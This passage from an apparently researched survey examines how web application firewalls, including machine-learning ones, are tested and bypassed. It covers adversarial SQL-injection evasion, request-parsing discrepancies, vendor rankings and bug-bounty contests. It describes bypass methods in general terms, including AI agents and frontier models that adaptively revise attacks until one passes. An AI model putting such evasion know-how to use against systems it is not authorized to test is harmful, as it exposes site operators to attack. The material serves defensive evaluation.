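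*AdvSQLi* also includes a small hardening experiment. The researchers added 1,341 attacks altered by random search to the training data of their other network, a CNN, and then attacked it with the guided search. The evasion rate fell from 26.46% to 18.36%, but accuracy on ordinary test requests also fell, from 99.90% to 96.10%, or roughly 114 more mistakes in 3,000. ModSec-AdvLearn achieved much larger gains with a smaller loss of accuracy, but it was tested against the same search program that had generated its training attacks.

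### When the firewall and the application read a request differently

A WAF has to parse a request before any rule or model can inspect it. If it parses the request differently from the application, an attack can get through without any disguise. For example, a form with several fields contains markers that show where each field begins and ends. If the WAF and the application interpret these markers differently, text that the WAF skips as filler can reach the application as the value of a field.

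Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, searched for such discrepancies automatically. They started with simple attacks that all their WAFs blocked and kept the attack text unchanged. A program then varied the rest of the request, meaning its headers and the structure of its body, in three common body formats. It sent 373,670 requests through five WAFs in default settings: AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare Pro and ModSecurity. Behind them ran six widely used frameworks, the software on which developers build web applications. (Some parts of the paper list seven, counting the basic web module of Node.js separately.)

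A request counted as a bypass only if the framework could still parse it and the attack text was intact in the parsed result. This check was needed because most WAFs let through requests that they cannot parse. If passing the WAF had been enough, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, although no application could have used them. The test applications stored the attack text without executing it, so the experiment shows only that attacks arrived in usable form. Any damage would depend on the application's weaknesses.

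After removing changes that contributed nothing, the researchers had 1,207 bypasses, which they sorted into 24 classes. They counted bypasses separately for each pair of WAF and framework, so one mistake in a WAF's parser can be counted several times. Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 does not give an evasion rate, because 373,670 depends mostly on how long the program ran. According to the abstract, the program found bypasses in all five WAFs, but the results table and the text both show none for AWS.

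For a learned WAF, the consequence is easy to write down. Let $h$ be the share of attack requests whose harmful content the parser hands to the model, and $d$ the model's detection rate on that content. If nothing else in the product reacts, the WAF's overall detection rate is

$$D = h\,d.$$

In most fixed test sets $h$ is 1, because the requests are well formed or the researchers have already extracted the parameter values. An attacker who knows a parsing discrepancy can send only requests for which $h$ is 0, and then a model with 99.9% detection stops no more attacks than one with 50%. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the altered attack never reaches the model. A model that also takes the raw structure of a request as input might flag the request as unusual. An operator could also have the WAF reject everything it can't parse, but this would cause some false alarms.

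An attacker can use the discrepancies only if real sites accept these body formats. Akhavani and colleagues looked at the "forgot password" pages of 100 popular websites and excluded about half, some because they were not in English. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used the traditional form format. The researchers sent those sites the same requests again in multipart format, and over 90% of the sites responded as before.

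This finding comes from about 35 password pages, though the abstract presents it as a finding about more than 90% of websites. Some of those pages may give the same response to any input, to hide which addresses have accounts. The result makes it likely that many applications accept both formats, but it doesn't support a precise percentage.

To show that the problem can be fixed, the researchers wrote HTTP-Normalizer, a program that sits in front of the WAF and checks multipart requests strictly against the official standards. It rejects requests that violate them and rewrites the rest in a single format, so that the WAF and the application should parse them the same way. In a test with 63 of the bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, all of which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked.

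The 63 bypasses tested were a sample of the 351 multipart bypasses, and the normalizer does not yet handle the formats behind the other 856, although the researchers claim success against "all bypass attempts presented in this work" in their abstract. They also didn't search for new requests that could get past the normalizer and the WAF together. They considered this unnecessary because the WAF would block anything that was not among the bypasses already found, but this is true only if they had found every bypass. The normalizer rejected none of the valid requests from the test suites of three software projects. It is unknown how many legitimate requests from old or unusual software it would reject on a busy site.

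### Which part of the product failed

When an attack passes a commercial WAF, the product has failed in that configuration on that date, but this does not necessarily mean that its machine-learning component failed. For example, both of the experiments above used Cloudflare's Pro plan. According to the plan table in Cloudflare's documentation, the machine-learning component, called the attack score, is available only on the Business and Enterprise plans. Unless the Pro plan included the attack score at the time, neither experiment tested Cloudflare's model.

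Even on a more expensive plan, a test in default settings would have measured only the hand-written rules, because the score blocks nothing until the customer writes a rule that uses it. Cloudflare also notes that some requests never get a score, either because another protection has already dealt with them or because the system skips them. Cloudflare's announcement of the Business version listed the kinds of attack the model looks for as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and a range of attacks that run commands on the server. Karakoc and Yilmaz describe the Cloudflare product in their 2026 comparison as having "ML enhanced detection", but their results for it involve the model only if their account had the score and a rule acting on it.

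Even when a model is running, its contribution depends on how the product combines it with the rules.

| Design | If an attack passes | If the product blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or model can block alone | Neither blocked it | At least one blocked it |
| Rules and model must both flag it | At least one did not flag it | Both flagged it |

With the design in the first row, a bypass is evidence that the model failed, if the model was switched on, received the attack and was set to block. With the design in the second row, which F5's risk scoring and FortiWeb use, a block is evidence that the model worked. Outside testers seldom know all of these details, and without them they can't tell from a bypass or a block whether the model worked.

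*AdvSQLi* notes that Wallarm, which supplements its signatures with machine learning, had low miss and evasion rates, and suggests that other vendors could make better use of AI. In the table above, however, ModSecurity, which had no machine-learning model, had lower rates than Wallarm for attacks in ordinary form. Wallarm's clear advantage was with JSON, which better parsing would explain just as well as machine learning.

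A more recent test has the same problem. *Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection with Parameter Pollution* (Mendes, 2025) reports a test of three handmade script injections on 17 WAF configurations, done for Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing. Two injections spread the script over several parameters, relying on the application to join the pieces. The simple attack got past three configurations, and the hardest got past 12. Three of the five configurations that blocked all three attacks were open-appsec, the open-source machine-learning WAF, at different sensitivities. Mendes concluded that machine learning was superior.

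The three open-appsec configurations used the same basic model, so their results are closer to one success than to three. The other two successes were Azure and Google Cloud Armor, which both used hand-written rules. Mendes then used Ethiack's AI agent to attack these five configurations. It bypassed open-appsec's least strict setting in 30 seconds and the other two settings about as quickly, and it also bypassed Azure. Only Cloud Armor, with its rules at maximum sensitivity, withstood the agent. Nobody measured false alarms, which could be numerous at that setting.

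Sixteen of the 17 configurations failed against either the handmade attacks or the agent, which is probably the source of the 94% in SC Magazine UK. Ethiack's own figure of 100% refers instead to whether its scanner could detect the site's vulnerability through each WAF.

In one part of the test, Mendes sent open-appsec enough traffic for it to start blocking the agent's first successful attack. The agent almost immediately found a similar attack that worked. This suggests that open-appsec had learned to recognise the first attack but not the wider class it belonged to, although one example is not much evidence.

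To measure what a learned component adds, a tester would need to run the same requests through the same version of a product with only the rules on, only the model on, both on, and both off. The run with both off would confirm that the attacks work. Every run should also include legitimate requests, because a model that blocks more attacks may just be blocking more of everything. No outside test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. It should be possible with Cloudflare's Enterprise plan, where customers can see the model's score and decide which rules use it. The tester would have to stop the other rules from blocking requests first, or many attacks would never reach the model.

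### Whether evasions carry over to other firewalls

Attackers can practise on an open-source WAF for as long as they like, but this helps them against a commercial product only if the same altered attacks pass both. *AdvSQLi* doesn't directly measure whether they do, because its program searched for attacks separately for each product. The researchers did record which classes of change worked against each product.

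One class of evasion technique worked against five of the seven products in all four request formats the researchers tried, but not against ModSecurity or AWS's own rules. A second class worked against only those two and Cloudflare. Changing letter case, an old trick, worked against none of the products. F5, Fortinet and Cyber Security Cloud supply rules for AWS's firewall, and the first class defeated all three but not AWS's own rules on the same platform. An attacker who had practised on ModSecurity would therefore have learned something useful against Cloudflare, but possibly very little about F5.

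An attack that gets past one firewall may not get past another that uses the same rule set. In Karakoc and Yilmaz's tests, ModSecurity and Coraza shared a rule set but had widely different results.

Parsing discrepancies depend on the application as well as the WAF. Akhavani and colleagues mention one class of bypass that works only when Google Cloud Armor protects an application built on Spring Boot, a Java framework. In every other combination they tested, either the WAF or the framework rejects the request. A company that uses a WAF with a published bypass therefore can't infer that its own site is exposed. Attackers can also find out which WAF and framework a site uses by sending such requests and noting which ones arrive.

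### Settings, updates and request limits

Researchers often test firewalls with their default settings because many customers never change them, and these defaults can hide serious gaps. According to PortSwigger's *Security research highlights web application firewall security risk*, the security consultancy Kloudle found that the WAFs from Google and AWS did not by default inspect request bodies above a certain size, a gap that a better model would not have closed.

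But default settings can also put a learned WAF at a disadvantage. FortiWeb has to collect samples from live traffic before its model takes effect, and a new test site may never receive enough. The hardest attack got through two FortiWeb configurations that Mendes tested, but the published settings don't show whether a trained model was active in either.

The rules also change without much notice. For example, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) note for the weekly update of 3 November announces better detection of attacks on a flaw in Adobe's online-shop software. If a test takes several weeks, the firewall may check the first and last requests against different rules. Testers can check for this by sending the same group of requests at the start and end and comparing the results.

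Some of these changes result from the tests. After the AutoSpear researchers reported their results, F5 updated its rules within three weeks and Wallarm within about a month. Cloudflare told them that it had "deployed some changes" but gave no details. The other vendors confirmed the flaws or promised improvements. For at least three of the seven products, the published rates were therefore measured against rules that the vendors have since changed. The researchers did not publish a second round of tests.

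Qu and colleagues also pointed out that the rule sets on Amazon's marketplace differ from the vendors' own WAFs. Dark Reading reported that Fortinet's separate products often did not have the same flaws as its AWS rules. The table's figure of 82% for F5 is therefore not a measure of F5's main product.

The WAFFLED tests also led to fixes. Google paid a reward and gave the report a high priority, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and the ModSecurity project acknowledged the bypasses. Microsoft was already replacing Azure's old default rule set and said the new one fixed the problem. Akhavani and colleagues ran the tests around July 2024 and presented them at a conference in December 2025. Responsible researchers give vendors time to fix flaws before publication, so their results are usually out of date by the time customers can read them.

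Request limits can distort results in either direction. If a service starts refusing all requests from a busy test machine, the tester may credit the filter with blocks that had nothing to do with the attacks. Without a limit, the attack program may get more tries than a real attacker would. The AutoSpear tests allowed up to 800,000 requests per product. Cloudflare customers define request limits themselves as separate rules, so a test of its default filter would normally leave them out. An attacker who needs only ten queries might stay below such a limit anyway.

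The results for AWS depended heavily on the test. In 2022, between 23% and 96% of the attacks in HttpParamsDataset got past Amazon's own rules, depending on the format. In 2024, a search using hundreds of thousands of requests found parsing discrepancies for four of five WAFs, but none for AWS's. In 2025, Amazon's rules blocked none of Mendes's three script injections, not even the simplest. These findings are compatible because the 2024 test started with attacks that AWS already blocked and checked whether an unusual request structure could hide them, while the other two checked whether the rules recognised the attacks at all.

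## Product comparisons by testing companies and vendors

Outside researchers usually look for weaknesses in a WAF, whereas a company buying one wants to know which product is best. Two publishers offer rankings. SecureIQLab is a testing company in Texas, and open-appsec is an open-source WAF project, backed by the security company Check Point, that ranks its own product alongside its competitors'. Their results can differ widely. Imperva's WAF has a perfect security score in SecureIQLab's latest ranking and detected 12% of attacks in open-appsec's.

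### How a testing company builds a comparison

SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Methodology V3.9* (2024), a draft of the method for the company's 2025 round, describes the whole process. (WAAP stands for "web application and API protection". An API is an interface through which programs use a service.) SecureIQLab picks market leaders, products that analysts or customers mention often, and newcomers. The draft lists 20 candidates. A vendor can't withdraw just because it expects a bad result. It has to convince SecureIQLab that its product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or that publication would not serve the public interest. If a vendor withdraws after the test, SecureIQLab reports only that it tested the product and did not publish the outcome.

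SecureIQLab sets up each product itself, following the vendor's recommendations or public documentation, and invites the vendor to check the settings. Before the test, staff run every attack against an unprotected application to confirm that the attack has an effect. Many academic test sets are built without this check. During the test, legitimate traffic runs alongside the attacks. Vendors then have up to two weeks to dispute the results. If a vendor's recording of the traffic contradicts SecureIQLab's, SecureIQLab accepts the vendor's version if the evidence is solid, and applies any correction to all the products.

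Vendors that formally take part in SecureIQLab's tests can see the test logs and comment on the report before publication. Readers get the scores but not the attacks, because SecureIQLab does not share missed attacks with third parties.

### What the 2024 scores contain

In 2024, SecureIQLab tried to test 15 products and completed 12. The summary table in its *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Validation Report v3.0* still has a row for Radware, with "Contact SecureIQLab" in place of scores. A reader can't tell from this whether the product did badly, the vendor objected or the installation failed.

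SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) gave Cloudflare 81.82% for security, the average of five category scores, and 89% for "operational efficiency". The group averages were 85.50% and 86%, respectively.

| Category | What it covers | Cloudflare | Average of 12 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP score | Nine classes of web weakness | 85.00% | 88.03% |
| Bots | Three tests with automated visitors | 67% | 65% |
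| Overload attacks | Seven tests | 100% | 92% |
| Resiliency | 103 varied forms of three kinds of attack | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Eleven checks of the WAF's own security | 91% | 95% |

SecureIQLab used more than 3,500 attacks. Nearly all of them must belong to the first row, which makes up a fifth of the score. The bot tests make up another fifth. Cloudflare blocked two of the three bots and let through one that misreported its browser. If it had blocked all three, its security score would have been about 88.5%, which is above the average instead of below it.

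Injection attacks, the subject of most of the research on learned WAFs, are one of the nine classes in the first row. A product that missed every one of them there would lose only about two points of its total. (It would presumably lose more in the resiliency row, which consists of injection attacks and cross-site scripting.)

The category results are more useful than the 81.82% total for judging protection against disguised attacks. Cloudflare blocked 100% of the SQL injections in the main set but only 76% of those in the resiliency set, where the other products averaged 92%. For attacks that inject operating system commands, its rate fell from 62.1% in the main set to 25% in the resiliency set.

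SecureIQLab scored operational efficiency by giving 0 to 3 points for each of 39 features, such as a customizable dashboard, single sign-on and help with payment-card rules. The score does not measure how well a product detects attacks. Cloudflare's 89% corresponds to 104 of 117 points.

False alarms did not count towards the security score. SecureIQLab simulated more than 6,500 visits in which customers browsed and bought things, and every product let at least 99.90% of them through.

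### The 2026 round

SecureIQLab published its latest round on 3 August 2026, after testing 12 products with the same 1,608 attacks and 1,487 legitimate requests. The average security score was 86.80%, up from 74.51% in 2025, but the company points out that the two rounds covered different vendors. Since 2024, the score has also expanded to include attacks on APIs, which SecureIQLab tested that year but did not count, and bots that use AI. Six products scored zero for protecting WebSocket, a protocol for continuous connections. At least one of them does not support WebSocket, and the score does not distinguish this from a failure to block attacks.

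SecureIQLab's average score for avoiding false alarms was 96.0%, down from 99.98% in 2024, so the average false alarm rate rose from 0.02% to 4%. The new set of legitimate requests is probably harder, since the products are unlikely to have become 200 times worse in two years.

Several vendors have published their own scores. F5 reports 92.75% for security and Harness 99.8%. Thales' *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* gives 100% for Imperva, which Thales owns, along with "zero false positives". Zero false positives in 1,487 requests is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.2% (at 95% confidence, if the requests are independent). At that upper limit, a site that receives 10 million requests a day would wrongly block 20,000 of them.

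Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026) lists more scores: 90.9% for Akamai, 76.3% for AWS and 60.9% for Cloudflare. Softprom distributes all of these products. Its headline places Cloudflare "among the leaders", but further down, the page ranks Cloudflare as an "Upcomer", a separate rank from "Leader".

### open-appsec's public comparison

open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* presents the third edition of its annual test, which the team ran in December 2025. The legitimate half of the data consists of 1,040,242 requests, recorded while people used 692 real websites. The other half contains 74,284 attacks, most of them from a collection that a German security company had put together from public lists. The test program sends everything to each product and records whether the product blocked it. The data and the program are public, so anyone who doubts a number can rerun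 the test, and a quick mode uses a random 5% of the requests.

The team ranks products by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of legitimate requests that pass. The table shows 10 of the 14 configurations.

| Product and setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-appsec, "critical" | 99.47% | 0.563% | 99.453% |
| open-appsec, default | 99.56% | 0.994% | 99.283% |
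| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.009% | 2.868% | 94.071% |
| AWS, Amazon's own rules | 79.891% | 6.046% | 86.922% |
| ModSecurity with CRS 4.20.0 | 92.257% | 18.638% | 86.81% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.907% | 25.4% | 86.254% |
| Cloudflare, two rule sets | 63.462% | 0.06% | 81.701% |
| Microsoft Azure, CRS 3.2 | 97.537% | 54.412% | 71.562% |
| Google Cloud Armor, level 2 | 91.006% | 56.999% | 67.004% |
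| Imperva, default (older test) | 11.97% | 0.009% | 55.981% |

The false alarm rates are the test's most valuable results, since hardly any other public test uses so much real traffic. But a million requests from 692 sites average only about 1,500 per site, and because false alarms cluster, the effective sample is much smaller than the number of requests. Azure's 54% false alarm rate shows how much tuning the product might need, but not the rate its customers experience.

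Publishing the data protects readers against invented numbers, but a vendor can still choose a test its own product will do well in. For the 2026 edition, for example, open-appsec added attacks padded with large amounts of filler, which it says were inspired by a recent vulnerability. It reports that two of the ten products it lists, including its own, inspected the whole request, three blocked oversized requests outright, and five let the attacks through. open-appsec concludes that inspecting the whole request requires machine learning combined with a particular way of reading requests. But the other product that did so was Google Cloud Armor, which open-appsec itself describes as running the hand-written CRS.

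Developers can also run each new version of their model on the same data before the next edition. open-appsec's false alarm rate at default settings fell from 1.436% to 0.994% in a year, which the team credits to a new version of its model. There is no evidence that the developers tuned it to the test, and competitors have the same opportunity because the data is public. Still, a model that does well on long-published attack lists may do much worse against other attacks, as the success of Mendes's AI agent against open-appsec suggests.

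The testers also had to use some judgement in choosing settings. They tested their own product without a learning period, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. Barracuda's WAF blocked nearly everything at first because of a limit on headers, so they switched the limit off. For Cloudflare, they activated two rule sets and don't mention the machine-learning score. SecureIQLab lets vendors check such choices before publication, but the article doesn't describe giving the other vendors that chance.

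Imperva's result is the most doubtful. open-appsec writes that soon after the new test began, Imperva's service stopped inspecting requests and redirected all of them to a non-existent address containing Check Point's name. The team took this as proof that someone had configured the service to recognise the test program. If so, a WAF vendor can detect a public test and treat it differently from real traffic, which is a problem for any test of a cloud service. However, this is a competitor's account, and it would not be unusual for a WAF to block a known attack tool. The team declared Imperva disqualified but kept its 11.97% from the previous edition in the ranking.

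Check Point sells open-appsec's technology as CloudGuard WAF and published the same comparison under the title *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026), so the two documents report a single test. A post in Check Point's user forum says that the comparison evaluated "14 WAF vendors", but it evaluated 14 configurations from ten suppliers.

### How the order changes with the test

SecureIQLab and open-appsec rank the same vendors differently. In SecureIQLab's 2026 scores, as listed by Softprom, Imperva (100%) is ahead of AWS (76.3%) and Cloudflare (60.9%). By open-appsec's balanced accuracy, AWS (86.9%) is ahead of Cloudflare (81.7%) and Imperva (56.0%).

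The difference in Imperva's results is too large for chance. Improvement between the two tests can't explain it either, because SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) on Imperva had already reported 98.78%. The settings might explain it, since SecureIQLab switched any rules that only reported attacks to blocking and followed vendors' public advice where a product needed tuning, while open-appsec used the default configuration. The attacks might also matter, because SecureIQLab had checked that its own worked, and some entries in public lists may do nothing. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the settings and individual results from both tests.

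False-alarm rates differ just as much between tests. In SecureIQLab's 2024 round, none of the 12 products, including Microsoft's WAF, flagged more than 0.10% of the simulated visits. open-appsec measured a rate of 54.4% for Microsoft's WAF, almost the same as in the previous edition of its comparison. Simulated shoppers on a test site evidently send much simpler requests than people do on the 692 real sites in open-appsec's test.

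Even one testing company's ranking can change within a year. After the 2025 round, SecureIQLab prepared a separate comparison of four vendors for Akamai. According to CIO's page on that comparison, Akamai outperformed Cloudflare by 40% and AWS by 109%. These must be relative differences, because no score exceeds 100%. AWS therefore scored at most 48%, well behind Cloudflare, which scored at most 71%. A year later, AWS was 15 points ahead of Cloudflare. The test method had changed by then, and both products may have changed too.

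Then there is the weight of a false alarm. Suppose that a missed attack costs an operator $c$ times as much as a blocked legitimate request. With $\pi$, $d$ and $f$ again standing for the share of attacks, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, the average cost per request is

$$\pi\,c\,(1-d) + (1-\pi)\,f.$$

Ranking products by balanced accuracy sets $c$, the harm of a missed attack relative to that of a blocked customer, to $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a missed attack counts as much as 999 blocked customers. That weight may be about right for a bank and far too high for a newspaper, where most attacks would hit pages with nothing to exploit.

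At $c = 50$, Cloudflare, which detects 63% of attacks with hardly any false alarms, beats F5's App Protect at default settings, although balanced accuracy puts App Protect 12 points ahead. App Protect is the better choice only when $c$ exceeds about 102. open-appsec's lead is less sensitive to $c$, because its stricter blocking threshold, "critical", beats Cloudflare whenever a missed attack is worth more than 14 false alarms. The vendor's choice of formula therefore does not explain its lead, although its choice of data may.

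Settings alone can change a product's ranking by several places. With its default setting, App Protect ranked behind only open-appsec. Its strict setting raised the detection rate by 7 percentage points but produced nearly nine times as many false alarms, which put it behind AWS and ModSecurity as well.

### Whether these tests include an adaptive attacker

Neither comparison measures what happens when an attacker changes a blocked attack and tries again. The open-appsec test sends a fixed list of requests. These include attacks padded to various lengths, but the program doesn't adjust the length based on the previous response.

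SecureIQLab's 2026 method comes closer to testing adaptive attacks. In a press release, SecureIQLab (2026) describes attacks "enhanced" with AI and three kinds of AI-assisted bot, and says that such bots now adapt during a visit to avoid detection, so the bot tests may include some adaptation. But every product received the same 1,608 attacks, so the AI must have helped write a fixed test set, as the language models did in Karakoc and Yilmaz's experiment. SecureIQLab's summary of the results gives no query budget or evasion rate.

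One practical reason to use a fixed list of attacks is that it treats all products equally. An adaptive program sends different attacks to each product, so a vendor could complain that its competitor had an easier test. An adaptive test would be fair if every product got the same starting attacks, search program and number of tries. Cloudflare has since built an adaptive tester for its own WAF to explore variations that "a fixed test might miss" (*We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models*, 2026).

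### Who pays, and what the testing standard requires

SecureIQLab says it funds these comparisons itself and that vendors have no influence on the results. It earns money from vendors afterwards. The 2024 method describes an "optional partnership" in which a vendor can obtain the marketing rights to its results. SecureIQLab's terms forbid anyone to use a report "as part of any marketing, promotion or sales activities" without consent.

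Selling rights to the results after the test is better than charging vendors to be tested, because the scores exist before any vendor pays. But only a vendor with a good result has much reason to pay, so buyers mostly hear about good results. A testing company that depends on this income also has an incentive to give several vendors good scores in each round. There is no evidence that SecureIQLab has altered a score, and it published a below-average one for Cloudflare, a large potential customer.

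A good example of the comparisons buyers see is SecureIQLab's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025), which Akamai commissioned, according to the title page. The report covers four vendors, while the 2025 round covered 15. Akamai's web page *Compare WAAP vendor efficacy data in this 2025 report* describes SecureIQLab as an "independent third-party" tester. The test may well have been independent, but the selection of rivals for a commissioned report may not have been.

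SecureIQLab follows the standard of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include testers and security vendors. The members approved a first draft in 2017, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. The standard requires testers to announce a test publicly, disclose who funded it, reveal conflicts of interest and treat all products equally. A vendor that registers as a "participant" may audit its product's configuration and attach a commentary. Testers may charge for involvement in a test but may not charge extra for participant status, according to a compliance report on another testing company (AMTSO, 2025).

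These rules would expose a tester who deliberately misconfigured a competitor's product. But a test can comply fully without realistic attacks, representative legitimate traffic or an adaptive attacker. In SecureIQLab (2026), a press release on a test of network firewalls, AMTSO's chief operating officer says the standard exists to show whether a tester applied its method equally to every product.

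AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026), the public record of the latest round, confirms compliance. It also shows that Imperva, which went on to score 100%, was the only one of the 12 vendors to register as a participant. The right to audit its settings may have helped Imperva, or vendors that expect to do well may be more willing to take part. The other 11 may have dealt with SecureIQLab informally, so the difference in registration is only a reason to ask how each product was set up.

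### Disputes over publication

Testers and vendors have fought over such questions in court, though the disputes concerned software that protects individual computers, not WAFs. In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, then a prominent testing company, to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product. The court refused to block publication. The following year, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent tests. In 2019, NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew the 2017 results and conceded that it had not configured the product properly. It later dropped its conspiracy suit and closed in 2020.

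Both sides had a point, because vendors that control access to their products can keep unfavourable results from the public, and a tester who gets the settings wrong can do real damage.

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmarks without the vendor's permission. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database benchmarks annoyed Oracle in the early 1980s. Other contracts allow publication if, for instance, the tester discloses enough for others to repeat the test. Terms differ between vendors and change over time, so a buyer or researcher has to read the current contract before testing. A ban on publication biases the public record even if every published number is correct, because the missing results are more likely to be unfavourable.

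Vendors have good reasons to keep some things secret. An attacker with a copy of the model could test attacks on it in private. A list of attacks that a product missed is useful to criminals until customers have installed a fix. Secrecy also keeps a test meaningful. If SecureIQLab published its 1,608 attacks, vendors could write a rule for each one, and next year's scores would be close to 100% with little gain in security. None of these reasons applies to the version tested, the settings, the number of attacks in each class or the false alarm rate.

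### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer can get better evidence than a ranking without access to the model or its training data. The buyer should first request a precise description of what the tester ran: the product and subscription plan, the version and date, the rule sets, the blocking threshold, any exceptions, and whether the machine-learning component was on and had finished learning. If the vendor is offering a different configuration, the score is for a different product. The vendor should also provide the results and number of attempts for each class of attack, because a product can score 82% overall but only 25% on one class.

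False alarms are easy to measure on the buyer's own site. The WAF can run for a few weeks in a mode that logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through, and staff can then check a sample of the flagged requests by hand. On a busy site, a single day covers far more legitimate requests than the 1,487 in SecureIQLab's latest test, and they come from the traffic the WAF would handle in use. It makes sense to repeat the count after tuning and to record how many hours the tuning took.

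A buyer can find out what the machine learning contributes by asking for results with the learned part switched off. If the product catches about as many attacks and raises about as many false alarms without it, the buyer is mostly paying for rules. Some vendors may be unable to separate the learned part from the rules, but they can at least say which of them made each decision.

The buyer should ask for written permission to run an adaptive test against a copy of its own application, because thousands of altered attacks look like a real break-in attempt and a cloud provider may suspend the account. The agreement should specify the starting attacks and the number of tries for each, and require a check that any variant that gets past the firewall still works as an attack. The test should run once with the usual limits on repeated requests and once without them, to show how much of the protection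 comes from the filter itself. In return, the buyer can promise to keep successful variants confidential until the vendor can block them.

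## Vendors' tests of their own firewalls and paid bypass contests

A vendor can attack its own WAF without anyone's permission and can find out why an attack got through. Some vendors now publish such tests, and others pay outsiders to look for bypasses. In both cases, adaptive attackers target a firewall that real customers use, which is rare in other published tests.

### What a vendor can see

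According to Cloudflare, its system cleans each request and puts it into a standard form, splits the text into pieces and computes statistics from them. Trained models then use these statistics to assign the request to a class such as SQL injection or give it an attack score. Someone who can inspect each step can find where the WAF missed an attack, while an outsider sees only that the request passed. If the cleaning step removed the part that revealed the attack, retraining the model would not help. If the request scored 23 and the customer blocks at 20 or below, the model nearly caught it. A score of 90 would mean that the model scored the attack as normal traffic.

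A vendor can also send the same attacks through the rules alone, the model alone, both and neither. Outside testers have not yet published this comparison. After a repair, the vendor can replay the attacks that got through and then let the attack program search again from the beginning, a step that WAFBooster's developers don't report taking. It can also run the new rule on live traffic without blocking anything and count the legitimate requests the rule would have blocked.

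### Cloudflare's test with frontier models

Cloudflare's *프런티어 사이버 모델에 대응하는 방법* supports using testers that adapt their attacks. It is the Korean edition of a June 2026 post about AI models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model can turn one attack into thousands of variants, but many of them share the feature that a firewall rule detects in the original, so the same rule may stop the rest. Attacks get past the rules when the model adapts them to the WAF. A model asked for a SQL injection writes a textbook example, but if it learns that a WAF is in place, it probes for what the WAF blocks and revises the attack until one version passes.

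On 29 September 2026, Cloudflare reported testing its own WAF with frontier AI models, adapting each request to what the WAF had previously blocked or passed. It tried six categories of attack on an authorized test copy of the system and found "detection gaps worth fixing".

Cloudflare's summary of the test doesn't name the models or give the number of requests, confirmed bypasses or repairs. A reader can conclude that an adaptive search found gaps in a large commercial WAF, but not how many there were or how many of the six categories they fell in. The result also can't be compared with the failure of the AI agents in PACEbench a year earlier, because those agents had to break into an application as well as get a request past the WAF.

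It is also unclear how much the learned attack score contributed. Cloudflare filed the post under both "WAF Attack Score" and "Managed Rules" (the rules it maintains for its customers), so the test probably involved both. A gap might mean that the model and the rules both missed an attack, or that the model gave it a suspicious score but nothing acted on the score.

The number of requests needed to find each gap would be especially useful, because a staging environment doesn't have to ban a persistent tester. In the June post, Cloudflare says that models attacking a well-defended target have to keep probing and often leave more traces than a careful human attacker would. On a live site, defenders could use those traces to detect a long search.

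Within the same hour, Cloudflare also published *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026), which introduces a security framework with AI-powered response and "a continuous learning loop". A test in which an adaptive program finds what fixed tests miss helps Cloudflare sell a product that adapts. Still, admitting to gaps carries some commercial risk, which makes the admission more believable than a perfect score would be.

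### Vercel's contest after React2Shell

React is a widely used library for building web pages. Next.js is a framework based on it and maintained by Vercel, which also hosts websites. On 3 December 2025, React and Vercel disclosed a flaw known as React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) and released a fix. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a vulnerable server by sending it a request. It received the maximum severity score of 10. Vercel had warned other hosting and security companies beforehand so that they could start blocking attacks before customers updated their software. The flaw's discoverer, Lachlan Davidson, writes on his website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), that the first real public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the disclosure.

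Vercel expected people to probe its WAF anyway, and decided to pay them for what they found. Its *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, published on 19 December, gives the terms and results. Vercel offered 50,000 dollars for each unique technique that got past the WAF. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws), set up the contest in under six hours. 116 researchers submitted 156 reports, of which Vercel validated 38. It paid 1 million dollars for 20 unique techniques.

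Vercel's staff reproduced each bypass, wrote a test case for it, changed the rules and deployed the new version worldwide. They released 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and the average response time per finding fell from two hours to 30 minutes. The test cases now run automatically whenever someone changes that part of the WAF. Anyone who returned on the second day was attacking a repaired firewall, so the repairs had to withstand new bypass attempts, which few of the academic repairs discussed earlier had to do.

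The figure of 20 is not certain. In *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*, forum user mtlynch quotes a participant who says Vercel paid for 23 unique bypasses, five of them found by her and Davidson. Vercel may have accepted a few more after its post, or the two sides may have counted similar bypasses differently. The payments don't resolve the difference. At 50,000 dollars each, 20 techniques come to exactly 1 million dollars, but Vercel also describes the total as "over" 1 million.

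Another team reports its winnings in Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses*. That sum isn't a multiple of $50,000, so some rewards may have been split or come from elsewhere. Hacktron says bypasses generally occur because the WAF lacks information about how the software behind it will interpret a request. WAFFLED found parsing discrepancies of this kind in other products. Vercel says it built support for React's own protocol into its WAF, and that WAFs often can't interpret such protocols.

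### Whether a learned model was involved

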